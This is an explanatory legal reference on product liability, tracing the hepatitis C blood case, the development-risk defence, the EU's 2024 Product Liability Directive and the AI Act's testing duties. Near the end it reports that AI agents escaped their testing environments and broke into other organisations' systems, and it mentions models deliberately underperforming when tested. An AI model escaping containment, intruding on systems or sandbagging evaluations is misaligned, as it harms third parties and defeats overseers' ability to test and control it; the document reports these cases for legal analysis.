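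Burton found the decision about surrogate tests difficult. A Council of Europe committee had declined to make a general recommendation in 1987, and the World Health Organization never recommended the tests. He still concluded that both tests should have been in use by 1 March 1988. They tended to pick out different donations, so using both gave more protection. The core antibody test would also have excluded some donors whom the blood services did not want anyway, such as former drug users. In a negligence case, the authorities would have had a good chance of defending their decision not to use the tests, because most countries had decided the same and many distinguished experts supported it.

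The delay in introducing the direct test was much harder to defend. Burton held that routine screening should have begun by 1 March 1990, eleven months after Ortho published the details. That allowed time for pilot studies, evaluation of the test and at least three months' preparation at the regional centres. He saw no need to wait for the American regulator's approval or for the confirmatory test that everyone knew was coming soon. Dr Harold Gunson, who had directed the national transfusion service, agreed in evidence that in retrospect screening should have started "certainly early in 1990". More than twenty countries had begun screening before the United Kingdom did.

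By a rough calculation, testing during the delay might have caught about 1,000 infected donations. Donors gave about 2.5 million units a year, or 3.75 million in the eighteen months between March 1990 and September 1991. If one donation in 2,000 was infected, the low end of the range in the judgment, about 1,900 infected donations reached the blood supply in that time. The first version of the test detected about 90% of infections with the most common strain, which made up some 40% of British cases, but only about a third of the rest, so it would have caught just over half of the infected donations.

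The Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024) concluded more broadly that the disaster could largely, though not entirely, have been avoided. About 26,800 people in the UK received infected blood by transfusion, according to the Hepatitis C Trust's *The Infected blood inquiry*. Successive governments had said that screening began at the earliest opportunity, but the Inquiry found that this was untrue, according to Planet Radio's *'Catalogue of failures, calamity, cover-up'*.

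The history of surrogate testing helps to explain why the British services were slow. The Infected Blood Inquiry's *Volume 5* describes a series of advisory groups that had no power to act and repeatedly wanted more data. In June 1981 Dr Brian McClelland, a transfusion director in Edinburgh, proposed a study that would have provided some of that data. The working party took no decision then or in January 1983, and after 1983 it did not meet until November 1986. In July 1987, members of the Scottish transfusion service wrote in *The Lancet* that surrogate testing was "inescapable". The government funded a study in April 1988, a month before Chiron's announcement, and the Inquiry's chronology records a committee agreeing to make no recommendation on ALT testing until that study was complete. Like the American blood banks, the British services waited for evidence that they were in a good position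 to collect themselves.

### A test that finds fewer than half

Burton also found that the authorities would have won on transfusions between March 1988 and March 1990 if they had been right that the defence concerned the individual bag. They should have been using the surrogate tests by then, but those tests would have missed 60% of infected donations, so the authorities could show that testing would probably not have revealed the infection in any given bag.

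The patient in *Simmons* lost because of this difficulty. In Burton's court the producer had the burden of proof, but could have discharged it with the statistics alone.

From March 1990 the authorities would have lost even on their own reading of the defence. The direct test alone would have detected most infections with the most common strain, but only 32% of infections with the other strains. Burton had held that the blood services should have been running the surrogate tests alongside it, and together the tests detected between 70% and 95% of infections, depending on the strain. Some patients would therefore have succeeded only because the blood services should still have been using the older, cruder surrogate tests after the better test arrived.

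He also had difficulty choosing the date. Information about the direct test was accessible from April 1989, but no blood service could have introduced it immediately. With some misgiving, he chose March 1990, by which time the authorities should have had the test running. Allowing this time is hard to reconcile with *Commission v United Kingdom*, where the court asked only what knowledge was accessible and did not mention time to act on it. The problem does not arise on Burton's main reading, because a producer that knows of a danger can insure against it or compensate the victims even before it can prevent it.

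### Later English judges on what counts as a defect

Burton's judgment had critics from the start. The law firm CMS, in *The Hepatitis C case*, questioned his decision to ignore whether a defect was unavoidable. The firm also reported officials' fears that the ruling could cost hundreds of millions of pounds if it applied to every unpreventable injury to patients.

Fifteen years later, another High Court judge, Mr Justice Hickinbottom, took up the criticism in *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016). The case concerned an artificial hip with a steel component that had fractured inside the patient. He held that the hip was not defective. According to *Product liability revisited* (McAdams, 2017), he reasoned that safety is a relative concept and that a court has to weigh a product's potential benefits against its risks. He thought that how easily a producer could have reduced a risk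 may affect how much safety the public is entitled to expect. He also saw no need to distinguish standard from non-standard products.

In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), Mrs Justice Andrews broadly agreed. More than 300 patients had sued over metal hip joints that shed tiny particles into the surrounding tissue. She too would consider whether a risk was avoidable, where the circumstances made that relevant. She assessed the level of safety that people were entitled to expect as of the date the product went on the market, but allowed later evidence to show whether the product had reached that level. The patients failed to prove that the joints fell short of it.

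The newer approach is more realistic about products such as artificial hips, which all wear out or break eventually, but it is less predictable. *One Step Forward and Two Steps Back in Product Liability* (2017) notes that *Wilkes* rejected much of Burton's framework while giving little guidance about when a product is defective. The newer approach also reopens the investigation into precautions, which Burton wanted to avoid, and the injured person has the burden of proof in that investigation.

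The hepatitis C claimants would probably still have won under *Wilkes* and *Gee*. Burton had found the blood defective from 1 March 1988 even if he took the available tests into account. Neither later case was decided on the development-risk defence, so his ruling that a known risk excludes the defence still stood.

### How a new test changes the defence

A new test has its greatest effect when it reveals a danger that nobody knew about. Once the results are accessible, every producer of that type of product loses the development-risk defence for anything it supplies afterwards. This applies even if the producer has never used the test and its competitors do not use it either.

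The defence can also fail when nobody has run the test. In *Abouzaid v Mothercare*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2000, an elastic strap on a baby's sleeping bag sprang back and its buckle hit a boy in the eye. No similar accident was on record when the company sold the product in 1990. The defence still failed, because the scientific knowledge of the time was enough for the company to have found the danger with a simple practical check.

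When the general danger is already known and the new test only identifies the bad units, the test's effect on the defence depends on how a court reads Article 7(e). On the German court's and Burton's reading, the producer has already lost the defence, so the test is irrelevant to it. On the Dutch reading, the producer keeps the defence until a usable test appears and may then lose it.

The two readings also give producers different reasons to look for a test. Suppose one unit in 10,000 has a known flaw that causes £500,000 of harm, so the expected harm is £50 per unit. Suppose also that a test costs £10 per unit and that every victim recovers in full unless the producer has a defence. The table shows the producer's expected cost per unit.

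| Situation | Known risk excludes the defence | Defence depends on the individual unit |
|---|---|---|
| No test exists | £50 | £0 |
| Test finds 80% of flaws, producer uses it | £20 | £10 |
| Test finds 80% of flaws, producer does not use it | £50 | £50 |
| Test finds 40% of flaws, producer uses it | £40 | £10 |
| Test finds 40% of flaws, producer does not use it | £50 | £0 |

Both rules encourage a producer to adopt the 80% test once it exists. Only the first encourages it to adopt the 40% test, which is worth using because it prevents £20 of harm for £10. The first rule also rewards a producer for developing the 80% test, since its expected cost falls from £50 to £20. Under the second rule, the same invention raises the producer's cost from nothing to £10, so the producer is better off if nobody develops the test.

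The figures in the first column assume that the flawed units are defective. If a court follows *Wilkes* and decides that people cannot expect protection from a flaw that no test can find, the producer may owe nothing until a test exists, and again has little reason to develop one.

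## The EU's new product liability rules for software and AI

Under the 1985 Directive, courts judged the development-risk defence by the scientific knowledge available when the producer supplied the product. That suited donated blood, which the blood service could not improve after delivery, but a software company can often keep changing its product for years after the sale. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules and allows knowledge that becomes available while the manufacturer still controls the product to defeat the defence.

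The new Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", but the old Directive covers only products placed on the market before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

### Software as a product

Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product, but the new definition includes it. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The rules don't cover free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

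Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the Directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Financial loss, breach of privacy or discrimination is not enough on its own. If a flaw in hospital software wipes patient records, an injured patient may be able to claim, but the hospital cannot.

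Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, which was the old test, or the safety that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including safety and cybersecurity requirements and any ability of the product to keep learning after release. It also considers when the product went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control after that, when that control ended. People may therefore be entitled to expect more safety from an app in its third year than at its launch, if the manufacturer still controls it.

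Under Article 7(3), the release of a better product, including a company's own improved version, is not enough by itself to make the older one defective. The article gives no protection against the results of a new test. Suppose an app detects 90% of skin cancers and a rival launches one that detects 95%. The rival's launch alone does not make the first app defective. But if a test then shows that the first app misses nearly every cancer of a particular kind, that result is evidence about the app itself, whether or not anyone sells a better one.

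### Getting at the manufacturer's test results

As before, a claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but need not prove that any particular test would have found the defect. This avoids the difficulty that led the patient in *Simmons* to lose. The claimant may still need the manufacturer's test results to prove the defect.

Article 9 lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can act to protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

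According to the recitals, a court can require a defendant to create new documents that compile or classify the available evidence. It could order an AI developer to produce a table of every dangerous failure recorded in its safety tests. It probably could not use Article 9 to make the developer run a new test. A developer that never ran the test has no results to withhold, so it also avoids the presumption against defendants who withhold evidence.

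Under Article 10, a court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle, so the claimant in the German mineral water case would have had an easier case under the new rules. Once a defect is proven, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.

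The most useful presumption for people injured by AI is in Article 10(4). It applies when, despite disclosure, a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical complexity. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The recitals list machine learning as an example of such complexity, and under them the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The presumption helps claimants more in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability than in those where "more likely than not" is enough.

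The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions, but this will be harder for a developer that skipped a reasonable test, because it has no result of its own to offer as evidence.

### How long the manufacturer has to keep up

Under Article 11(1)(e), the manufacturer must prove that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". The standard is still the most advanced accessible knowledge, as in *Commission v United Kingdom*.

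A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through someone else, even if it chooses not to. The recitals state that the Directive creates no duty to provide updates. The developer of a cloud service normally has control until it shuts the service down.

The word "or" leaves some doubt. The better reading is that the manufacturer has to show that the defect was undiscoverable throughout the period of control, but no court has yet ruled on it. A manufacturer could argue instead that it may choose either the launch date or the period of control, and so keeps the defence if nobody could have found the defect at launch. The added words would then have almost no effect, because knowledge usually grows and the launch date would nearly always suit the manufacturer better. The matching recital also counts against this argument, because it refers only to the period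 of control.

Article 11(2) restricts a separate defence, which excuses a manufacturer if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. A manufacturer cannot use this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and that cause was within its control.

### A medical app and a test published after its release

Suppose a company releases an app in January 2027 that examines photographs of moles and tells users whether to see a doctor. A woman installs it that month. In May 2028, researchers publish a new test that shows the app reports many melanomas as harmless when a phone has automatically smoothed the picture. The company could correct the fault with an update but does nothing. In March 2029, the app reports the woman's melanoma as harmless, and the cancer has spread by the time a doctor sees it.

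The researchers' results are good evidence of a defect. The woman also has to link the defect to her injury, and the presumptions may help her. The company then has to prove that the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the fault at any time between January 2027 and March 2029. It cannot, because the test had been public for ten months. As under the old rules, it makes no difference that the company never read the research, that the test was expensive or that no competitor used it.

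The answer changes if the company had permanently given up the ability to update the app before the test appeared. The table shows how the dates affect the defence under the better reading of Article 11.

| Control ends | Injury | Does the May 2028 test defeat the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Has not ended | March 2029 | Yes |
| September 2028 | March 2029 | Yes, because it appeared during the period of control |
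| December 2027 | March 2029 | No |
| Has not ended | February 2028 | Unclear |

In the third row, the company still has to prove that nobody could have found the fault by December 2027. It may fail, as Mothercare did in *Abouzaid*, if the researchers used only ordinary photographs and methods already familiar in 2026.

The last row is uncertain because Article 11 does not end the period at the date of the injury. On a literal reading, the defence would fail if a test was published three months after the woman's injury, because the company still controlled the app. A court would probably disregard knowledge that came too late to help her.

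The article also allows no time to act on a new test. If the injury had happened in June 2028, the company would already have lost the defence, even though it would have had only a few weeks to prepare an update. Mr Justice Burton allowed the blood services eleven months to introduce hepatitis C screening, but only on a reading of the law that he rejected. If the company had sent out a correction and the woman had carelessly failed to install it, a court could reduce her damages or refuse them.

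These rules give a company some reason to end its control over a product early, before anyone finds a fault. This would be risky, because the company would still be liable for faults that were already discoverable but could no longer correct them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act separately requires security support for many digital products.

Claims against the company expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the period, but ordinary updates do not. The old rules, with their fixed date, would apply if the same app had gone on sale in November 2026.

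### Does the defence suit AI?

Izquierdo Grau doubts that AI manufacturers should be able to use the development-risk defence at all. His analysis, based on the 2022 proposal for the Directive and later amendments, considers products that learn unexpected behaviour, gain new functions after release or have unknown security weaknesses.

His example of a product that learns is a self-driving car, which bases its decisions on data from its own journeys and from the rest of the fleet. He argues that this makes the car's behaviour more predictable, and that any remaining unpredictability is a risk implicit in every AI product, so it cannot count as unknown. The first point is weak, because knowing what data a system learned from does not let anyone foresee a particular mistake.

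His second point resembles Burton's ruling that a known risk excludes the defence, but the result depends on how broadly a court defines the risk. Blood specialists knew that some transfusions transmitted hepatitis, and roughly how often. If it is enough to know that AI systems sometimes behave unexpectedly, the defence is never available for AI products. By the same argument, it would never be available for new medicines, because everybody knows that medicines can have undiscovered side effects.

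On new functions and security, Izquierdo Grau relies mainly on the manufacturer's control of the product. A manufacturer can send out updates and consult a European database of known vulnerabilities, so it will struggle to show that it could not have discovered a weakness. He concludes that while the product is within its control, a manufacturer cannot use the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Article 11(2) of the final Directive, however, removes only the defence that the defect arose later, so a manufacturer in control can still argue that nobody could have found the defect. The database does not refute that argument, because it lists only vulnerabilities that people have already found.

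He would keep the defence only for medicines and food, where he thinks a fair balance between producers and victims requires it. Spanish law does almost the opposite, excluding the defence for those products.

Supporters of abolishing the defence argue that AI is inherently unpredictable and that the companies selling it should bear the risk. Izquierdo Grau adds that the defence could leave injured people without compensation. The defence also gives manufacturers a reason to make their products difficult for outsiders to examine, because a published test can defeat the defence.

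Supporters of the defence can cite the asbestos companies' argument about pricing unknown hazards and the need to protect innovation. Most respondents to the Commission's public consultation opposed removing it. The control period is a reasonable compromise for software because it protects people injured after someone discovers a danger. Abolishing the defence would help those injured earlier, who still bear their own losses.

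### Which countries have adopted the rules

The Commission's 2022 proposal would have required every country to offer the defence. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* records that national governments wanted to keep their freedom to exclude it. Article 18 therefore lets a country keep an existing exclusion if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exclusion must cover specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate, and the country must wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion. So a country that has always had the defence cannot abolish it for all products, but it could probably do so for medical AI.

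The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) and the survey *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) describe what some countries have chosen. Several of these choices were still in draft.

| Country | Development-risk defence |
|---|---|
| Finland | Excluded |
| Hungary | Kept, but limited for medicines used as instructed |
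| Germany | Kept, except for genetically engineered products; certain medicines have their own liability law |
| Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Netherlands, Slovakia, Sweden | Kept, in some cases with exceptions for particular sectors |

None of the exceptions the two surveys describe is specific to AI. If control of the mole app had ended before the test appeared, the woman might win in Finland but lose in Germany.

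Each EU country has to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, because it does not apply directly to companies. By late summer only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since adopted its law too. Its parliament, the Bundestag, passed it on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria had only a ministry draft, and five days before the deadline its government had still not sent a bill to parliament. In a country that misses the deadline, victims may have to rely on the old national law for a time, although courts should interpret it in line with the Directive as far as possible.

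*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes the German law as the country's first comprehensive revision of product liability since 1989. DIHK, the national body for chambers of commerce, objected to its rules on disclosing evidence in *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). It argued that disclosure contradicts basic principles of German civil procedure and that companies would have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing expeditions. That would be a real burden, but the documentation would also help a court establish what a company had tested and when.

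Access to test results may also vary between countries. Freeman and colleagues note that Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order newly compiled documents. Under Finland's draft, courts can only order how existing evidence is presented and cannot use fines to enforce those orders.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Businesses harmed by AI, and people who suffer discrimination or purely financial loss, usually have to rely on other national law, including negligence. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make such fault-based claims easier to prove.

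The proposal would have left the standard of care to existing law but allowed courts to order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. Once a breach was established, the court could also have presumed that it had affected what the AI system did, if this was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the harm. The defendant could have rebutted both presumptions.

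A claimant who alleged that a developer had carelessly skipped a safety test would still have had to show that reasonable care required the test, unless the developer had withheld the evidence. But if the presumption about causation applied, the developer would have had to show that the test would probably have made no difference. In an ordinary negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that it probably would have.

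The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Interest in it revived in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parties that support Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, split over the issue in the European Parliament on 22 October.

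Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. She pointed out that when a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had also repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right group, is among those who see gaps in the law, so the division does not follow party lines exactly.

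Kokalari's argument does not cover compensation. Regulators can fine companies under the AI Act, but the fines do not go to the people harmed. Van Sparrentak's comparison is not quite right either, because the new product liability rules will treat a consumer's claim over dangerous AI software much like one over an exploding charger. Her point about testing is stronger, because if an AI agent breaks into another company's systems before its release, the developer may not have put any product on the market, and the victim is a company, so the product liability rules give it no claim. The victim can still sue for negligence, but it must prove breach and causation, as usual.

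## European technical standards and the AI Act's testing duties

The AI Act, which Kokalari considered a full rulebook, requires developers to test their systems but leaves most of the detail to technical standards and a code of practice. A standard can name a test and set a pass mark, which gives a company far more certainty than Hand's formula does. But standards take years to write, so a company may follow one and still use an outdated test.

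### From a request to a presumption

EU product laws usually state safety requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards supply the detail. A 2012 regulation governs how they come about:

1. The Commission consults national governments and then asks one of the European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write a standard by a certain date.
2. A technical committee drafts it. National standards bodies choose the experts, many of whom work for manufacturers.
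3. The national bodies collect public comments, normally for twelve weeks, and later vote on the final text, which takes another eight.
4. The Commission checks the standard against its request and the law, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it is satisfactory.
5. From then on, regulators presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. This is the presumption of conformity.

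A manufacturer can ignore the standard and prove in some other way that its product complies, but this is usually more expensive and less certain.

If a standard falls short, a national government or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection. The Commission may then withdraw the citation or restrict it. In January 2015, it restricted the citation of a standard on earth-moving machinery, so following the clause on the operator's field of view no longer gave a presumption of conformity. Injured people and rival companies cannot lodge a formal objection themselves.

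This procedure is slow to adopt a new test. Comments and voting alone take nearly five months, even if the draft does not change. The committee also works by consensus, so its members usually need to know a test well before they will agree to prescribe it. A revised standard gives no presumption until the Commission cites it, and the old edition often keeps its presumption during a transition period. A manufacturer can therefore rely on the presumption for a while by using a test that specialists know to be inferior.

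### The three levels in the Kalkar decision

German law has terms for how far a legal duty goes beyond established practice. They come from a Constitutional Court decision of 8 August 1978 about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. According to Quimbee's *Kalkar Case I*, the plant received its licence in 1972 and a farm owner challenged it. The Atomic Energy Act required "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", and the court had to decide whether parliament could set such an open-ended standard.

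The court upheld the statute and compared its wording with two less demanding phrases. The table applies all three wordings to the hypothetical contaminant test from the start of this reference. Researchers published that test in 2010, a supplier sold it as a kit from 2013, and most manufacturers used it by 2016.

| Level | What it requires | When the test becomes necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What most practitioners accept and have proved in use | About 2016 |
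| State of technology | The most advanced methods that work in practice, even if most practitioners have not accepted them | About 2013 |
| State of science and technology | Whatever the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary | 2010, if the research was convincing |

The court observed that the first level is the easiest to apply, because a judge only has to find out what practitioners think, but it always lags behind technical progress. At the second level, the judge has to engage with the experts' disagreements. At the third, the authority must refuse the licence if a necessary precaution is not yet possible with current technology.

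The three levels brought some order to the many such phrases in German legislation. Writers had counted about forty, according to DVGW, the German gas and water industry's technical association. A harmonised standard is usually close to the first level, whereas the development-risk defence uses the third.

### Why a standard is only a minimum in court

Following a standard does not by itself defeat a claim for damages. The presumption of conformity concerns whether a company may sell a product, whereas a court hearing a damages claim must decide whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a contract case about stone that swelled and damaged an Irish building, the European Court of Justice similarly held that a presumption in the EU's rules on construction products did not bind a national court deciding whether the stone was of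 merchantable quality.

A German case about airbags shows how much more a manufacturer may have to do. A driver claimed that his side airbags had gone off without a collision, injuring an artery in his neck and causing a stroke. The appeal court rejected his claim. According to the summary of its reasons in the copy of the judgment published by DGUV (2009), the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers, the court found that hard blows to the underside of the car had caused vibrations very similar to those of a crash, and that the state of technology offered no way to prevent the airbags from going off by mistake. It thought it irrelevant that engineers could have improved the system.

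The Federal Court of Justice overturned that decision in June 2009. It held that a manufacturer must use the reasonable safety measures that the latest state of science and technology makes possible when the product goes on the market. Usual industry practice does not set the standard, because a whole industry can fall behind. Austrian courts use almost the same wording, as a judgment discussed by Spitzer (2010) shows.

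However, the court held that a manufacturer has to adopt a safer design only once it is ready for mass production, not while it is still on the drawing board or in trials. In practice, this brings the duty closer to the second Kalkar level, despite the court's reference to science. If no available design removes the danger, the manufacturer must consider whether the product's benefits justify selling it, and may have to warn buyers. The appeal court had not examined these questions properly, so it had to hear the case again.

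The limit may matter less for tests than for designs. A new airbag sensor needs suppliers, a production line and crash trials, but another laboratory can run a software test the same week researchers publish its code. A manufacturer that runs the test may discover a danger it cannot yet remove. Under the airbag decision, it would still have to decide whether to keep selling the product and what to tell buyers.

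Under both the old and the new Product Liability Directives, a manufacturer is not liable if the defect exists because the product complied with mandatory legal requirements. For example, if a law requires every heater to contain a certain chemical and the chemical proves toxic, the manufacturer has a defence because it could not lawfully have sold a safer heater. The defence does not cover a manufacturer that followed a voluntary standard or met a legal minimum it was free to exceed, because that manufacturer had a choice.

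This defence will seldom help AI developers. The AI Act mostly requires "appropriate" levels of safety and does not dictate a design, so a developer would struggle to show that the Act forced it to build a defective system or prevented it from running a better test.

### Testing duties for high-risk AI systems

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists safety components in transport, robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applications as examples. Under Article 9, the developer must test such a system before release, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit its purpose. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness against errors and protection from attacks such as deliberately corrupted training data. The developer must state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

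Under Article 8, compliance with these duties must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". That phrase seems close to the lowest Kalkar level, because a method that few specialists have accepted is unlikely to count as "generally acknowledged".

Suppose a developer runs all the usual accuracy tests on a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency. Researchers then publish a new test showing that the system often gives low priority to heart attacks when the caller has a strong accent. Article 8 may not require other developers to use the test until more specialists accept it. But if a caller dies after publication and the system was still within the developer's control, the developer can no longer rely on the development-risk defence. The developer may therefore comply with the AI Act and still have to pay damages.

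Technical standards were supposed to spell out what the AI Act's high-risk duties require. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy and robustness, by the end of April 2025. They missed that deadline. Their first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management. That month they also adopted emergency measures, such as skipping the final vote when a draft had already won enough support, hoping to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. The Commission would still have to assess and cite them.

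The missing standards were a main reason for postponing the duties. High-risk systems used in fields such as employment and emergency services were due to be covered from 2 August 2026, and AI built into regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than these dates. The final law instead fixes the dates, so developers may still have to comply without a standard.

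Fixed dates are better for injured people because, without them, slow drafting by a committee that includes many industry experts could have delayed the duties further. They are harder on small companies, which need a standard more than large ones do because they cannot easily design and defend their own testing programme.

### General-purpose models and the forefront of research

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other companies build products on it. The Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it describes as having systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the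 model do something dangerous.

The Act does not define "state of the art". Until there is a harmonised standard, developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as best at a given time.

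This definition rules out custom as a defence more explicitly than Hand did in the tugboat case. If every leading developer uses one test and researchers have produced a clearly better one, the test in common use is only best practice. In Kalkar terms, the definition belongs at the second level or somewhat above it, because it includes research as well as technology. The German text of Article 55 uses *Stand der Technik*, the name of the second level.

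The state of the art also includes how testers run an evaluation. They must try to draw out everything the model can do, with at least the skill of the people who might misuse it. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. A developer that chooses the right test but runs it with weak prompts and too little computing power therefore fails to meet the Code.

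Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model. After release, they must redo the affected parts if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety has been seriously undermined. The Code's examples of such grounds include a serious incident, a significant change in the model's abilities, and developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods". A new test can therefore trigger a new evaluation of a model that has not changed.

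The wording leaves open how good the new test must be. On a strict reading, any material improvement in methods is enough. A developer could argue that the improvement must cast real doubt on its earlier conclusion. The second reading is more sensible, because a better test adds little when an earlier test has already ruled out the danger by a wide margin. But developers could abuse this reading, since they may not know whether their earlier conclusion is doubtful until they have run the new test.

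The Code gives the developer a "reasonable amount of time" to do this work after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update. The developer must send the updated report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it. Since the Code treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, a developer that starts at once might need about five weeks in total. Developers must also update the report on their most capable models every six months, with exceptions for models that have not changed or that they will soon replace.

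A signatory can do something other than the most advanced test in several situations:

- It can use a simpler method if that method conclusively rules out the risk.
- It can rely on an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.
- It can skip outside evaluation of a model that is no more capable or dangerous than one it has already assessed.
- It can use a method of its own that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently, which the Code welcomes as an advance in the state of the art.

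A developer can also decline to sign the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55, and it has to persuade the Commission of its compliance without the help of an agreed method.

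### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

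The European Commission can now test a model itself. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets it demand access to a model's source code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and to the computers that run it. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This partly solves the problem of tests that only the defendant can run for the regulator, but not for an injured person, who has no such power.

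The first inquiries into particular companies concern tests that went wrong. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems. According to a news report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

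The European Commission was preparing formal investigations in early December but had not opened any, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

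The companies' best legal argument is that Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. For this reason, lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act applied to the incidents. The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although the Act's definition of that phrase seems written for planned trials and fits an accidental escape poorly.

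One way to reconcile the two articles is to separate models already on the market from those that are not. Once a company has released a model, the exclusion no longer covers further tests of it. The Commission's argument is weaker before release. But if the exclusion covered every internal test, the word "development" in Article 55 would have little effect, and a model can do serious damage before anyone sells it.

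These inquiries may not settle what counts as a state-of-the-art evaluation. A company can run an excellent test in an insecure environment, so a finding about the environment would not settle whether the test itself was state of the art. The questions about outside evaluation are more likely to produce guidance on the choice of test.

The AI Office also has limited capacity to judge the latest methods. Agence Europe reported, before the powers took effect, that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code had recommended 100 in the safety unit and 200 in all. The European Commission says a panel of 60 independent scientists advises the AI Office on evaluation methods. That advice should help. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control.

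### What a breach would be worth to an injured person

The AI Act itself gives injured people no right to compensation, but its testing duties may still help them in claims under other laws.

The high-risk duties should be the most useful to claimants. They protect people's health and safety, so breaching them can lead a court to presume a defect under the new product liability rules. If the developer of the emergency-call system never tested it against thresholds chosen in advance, the family of the caller who died could rely on that failure. The family could not do so for a death before December 2027, because the duty would not yet apply.

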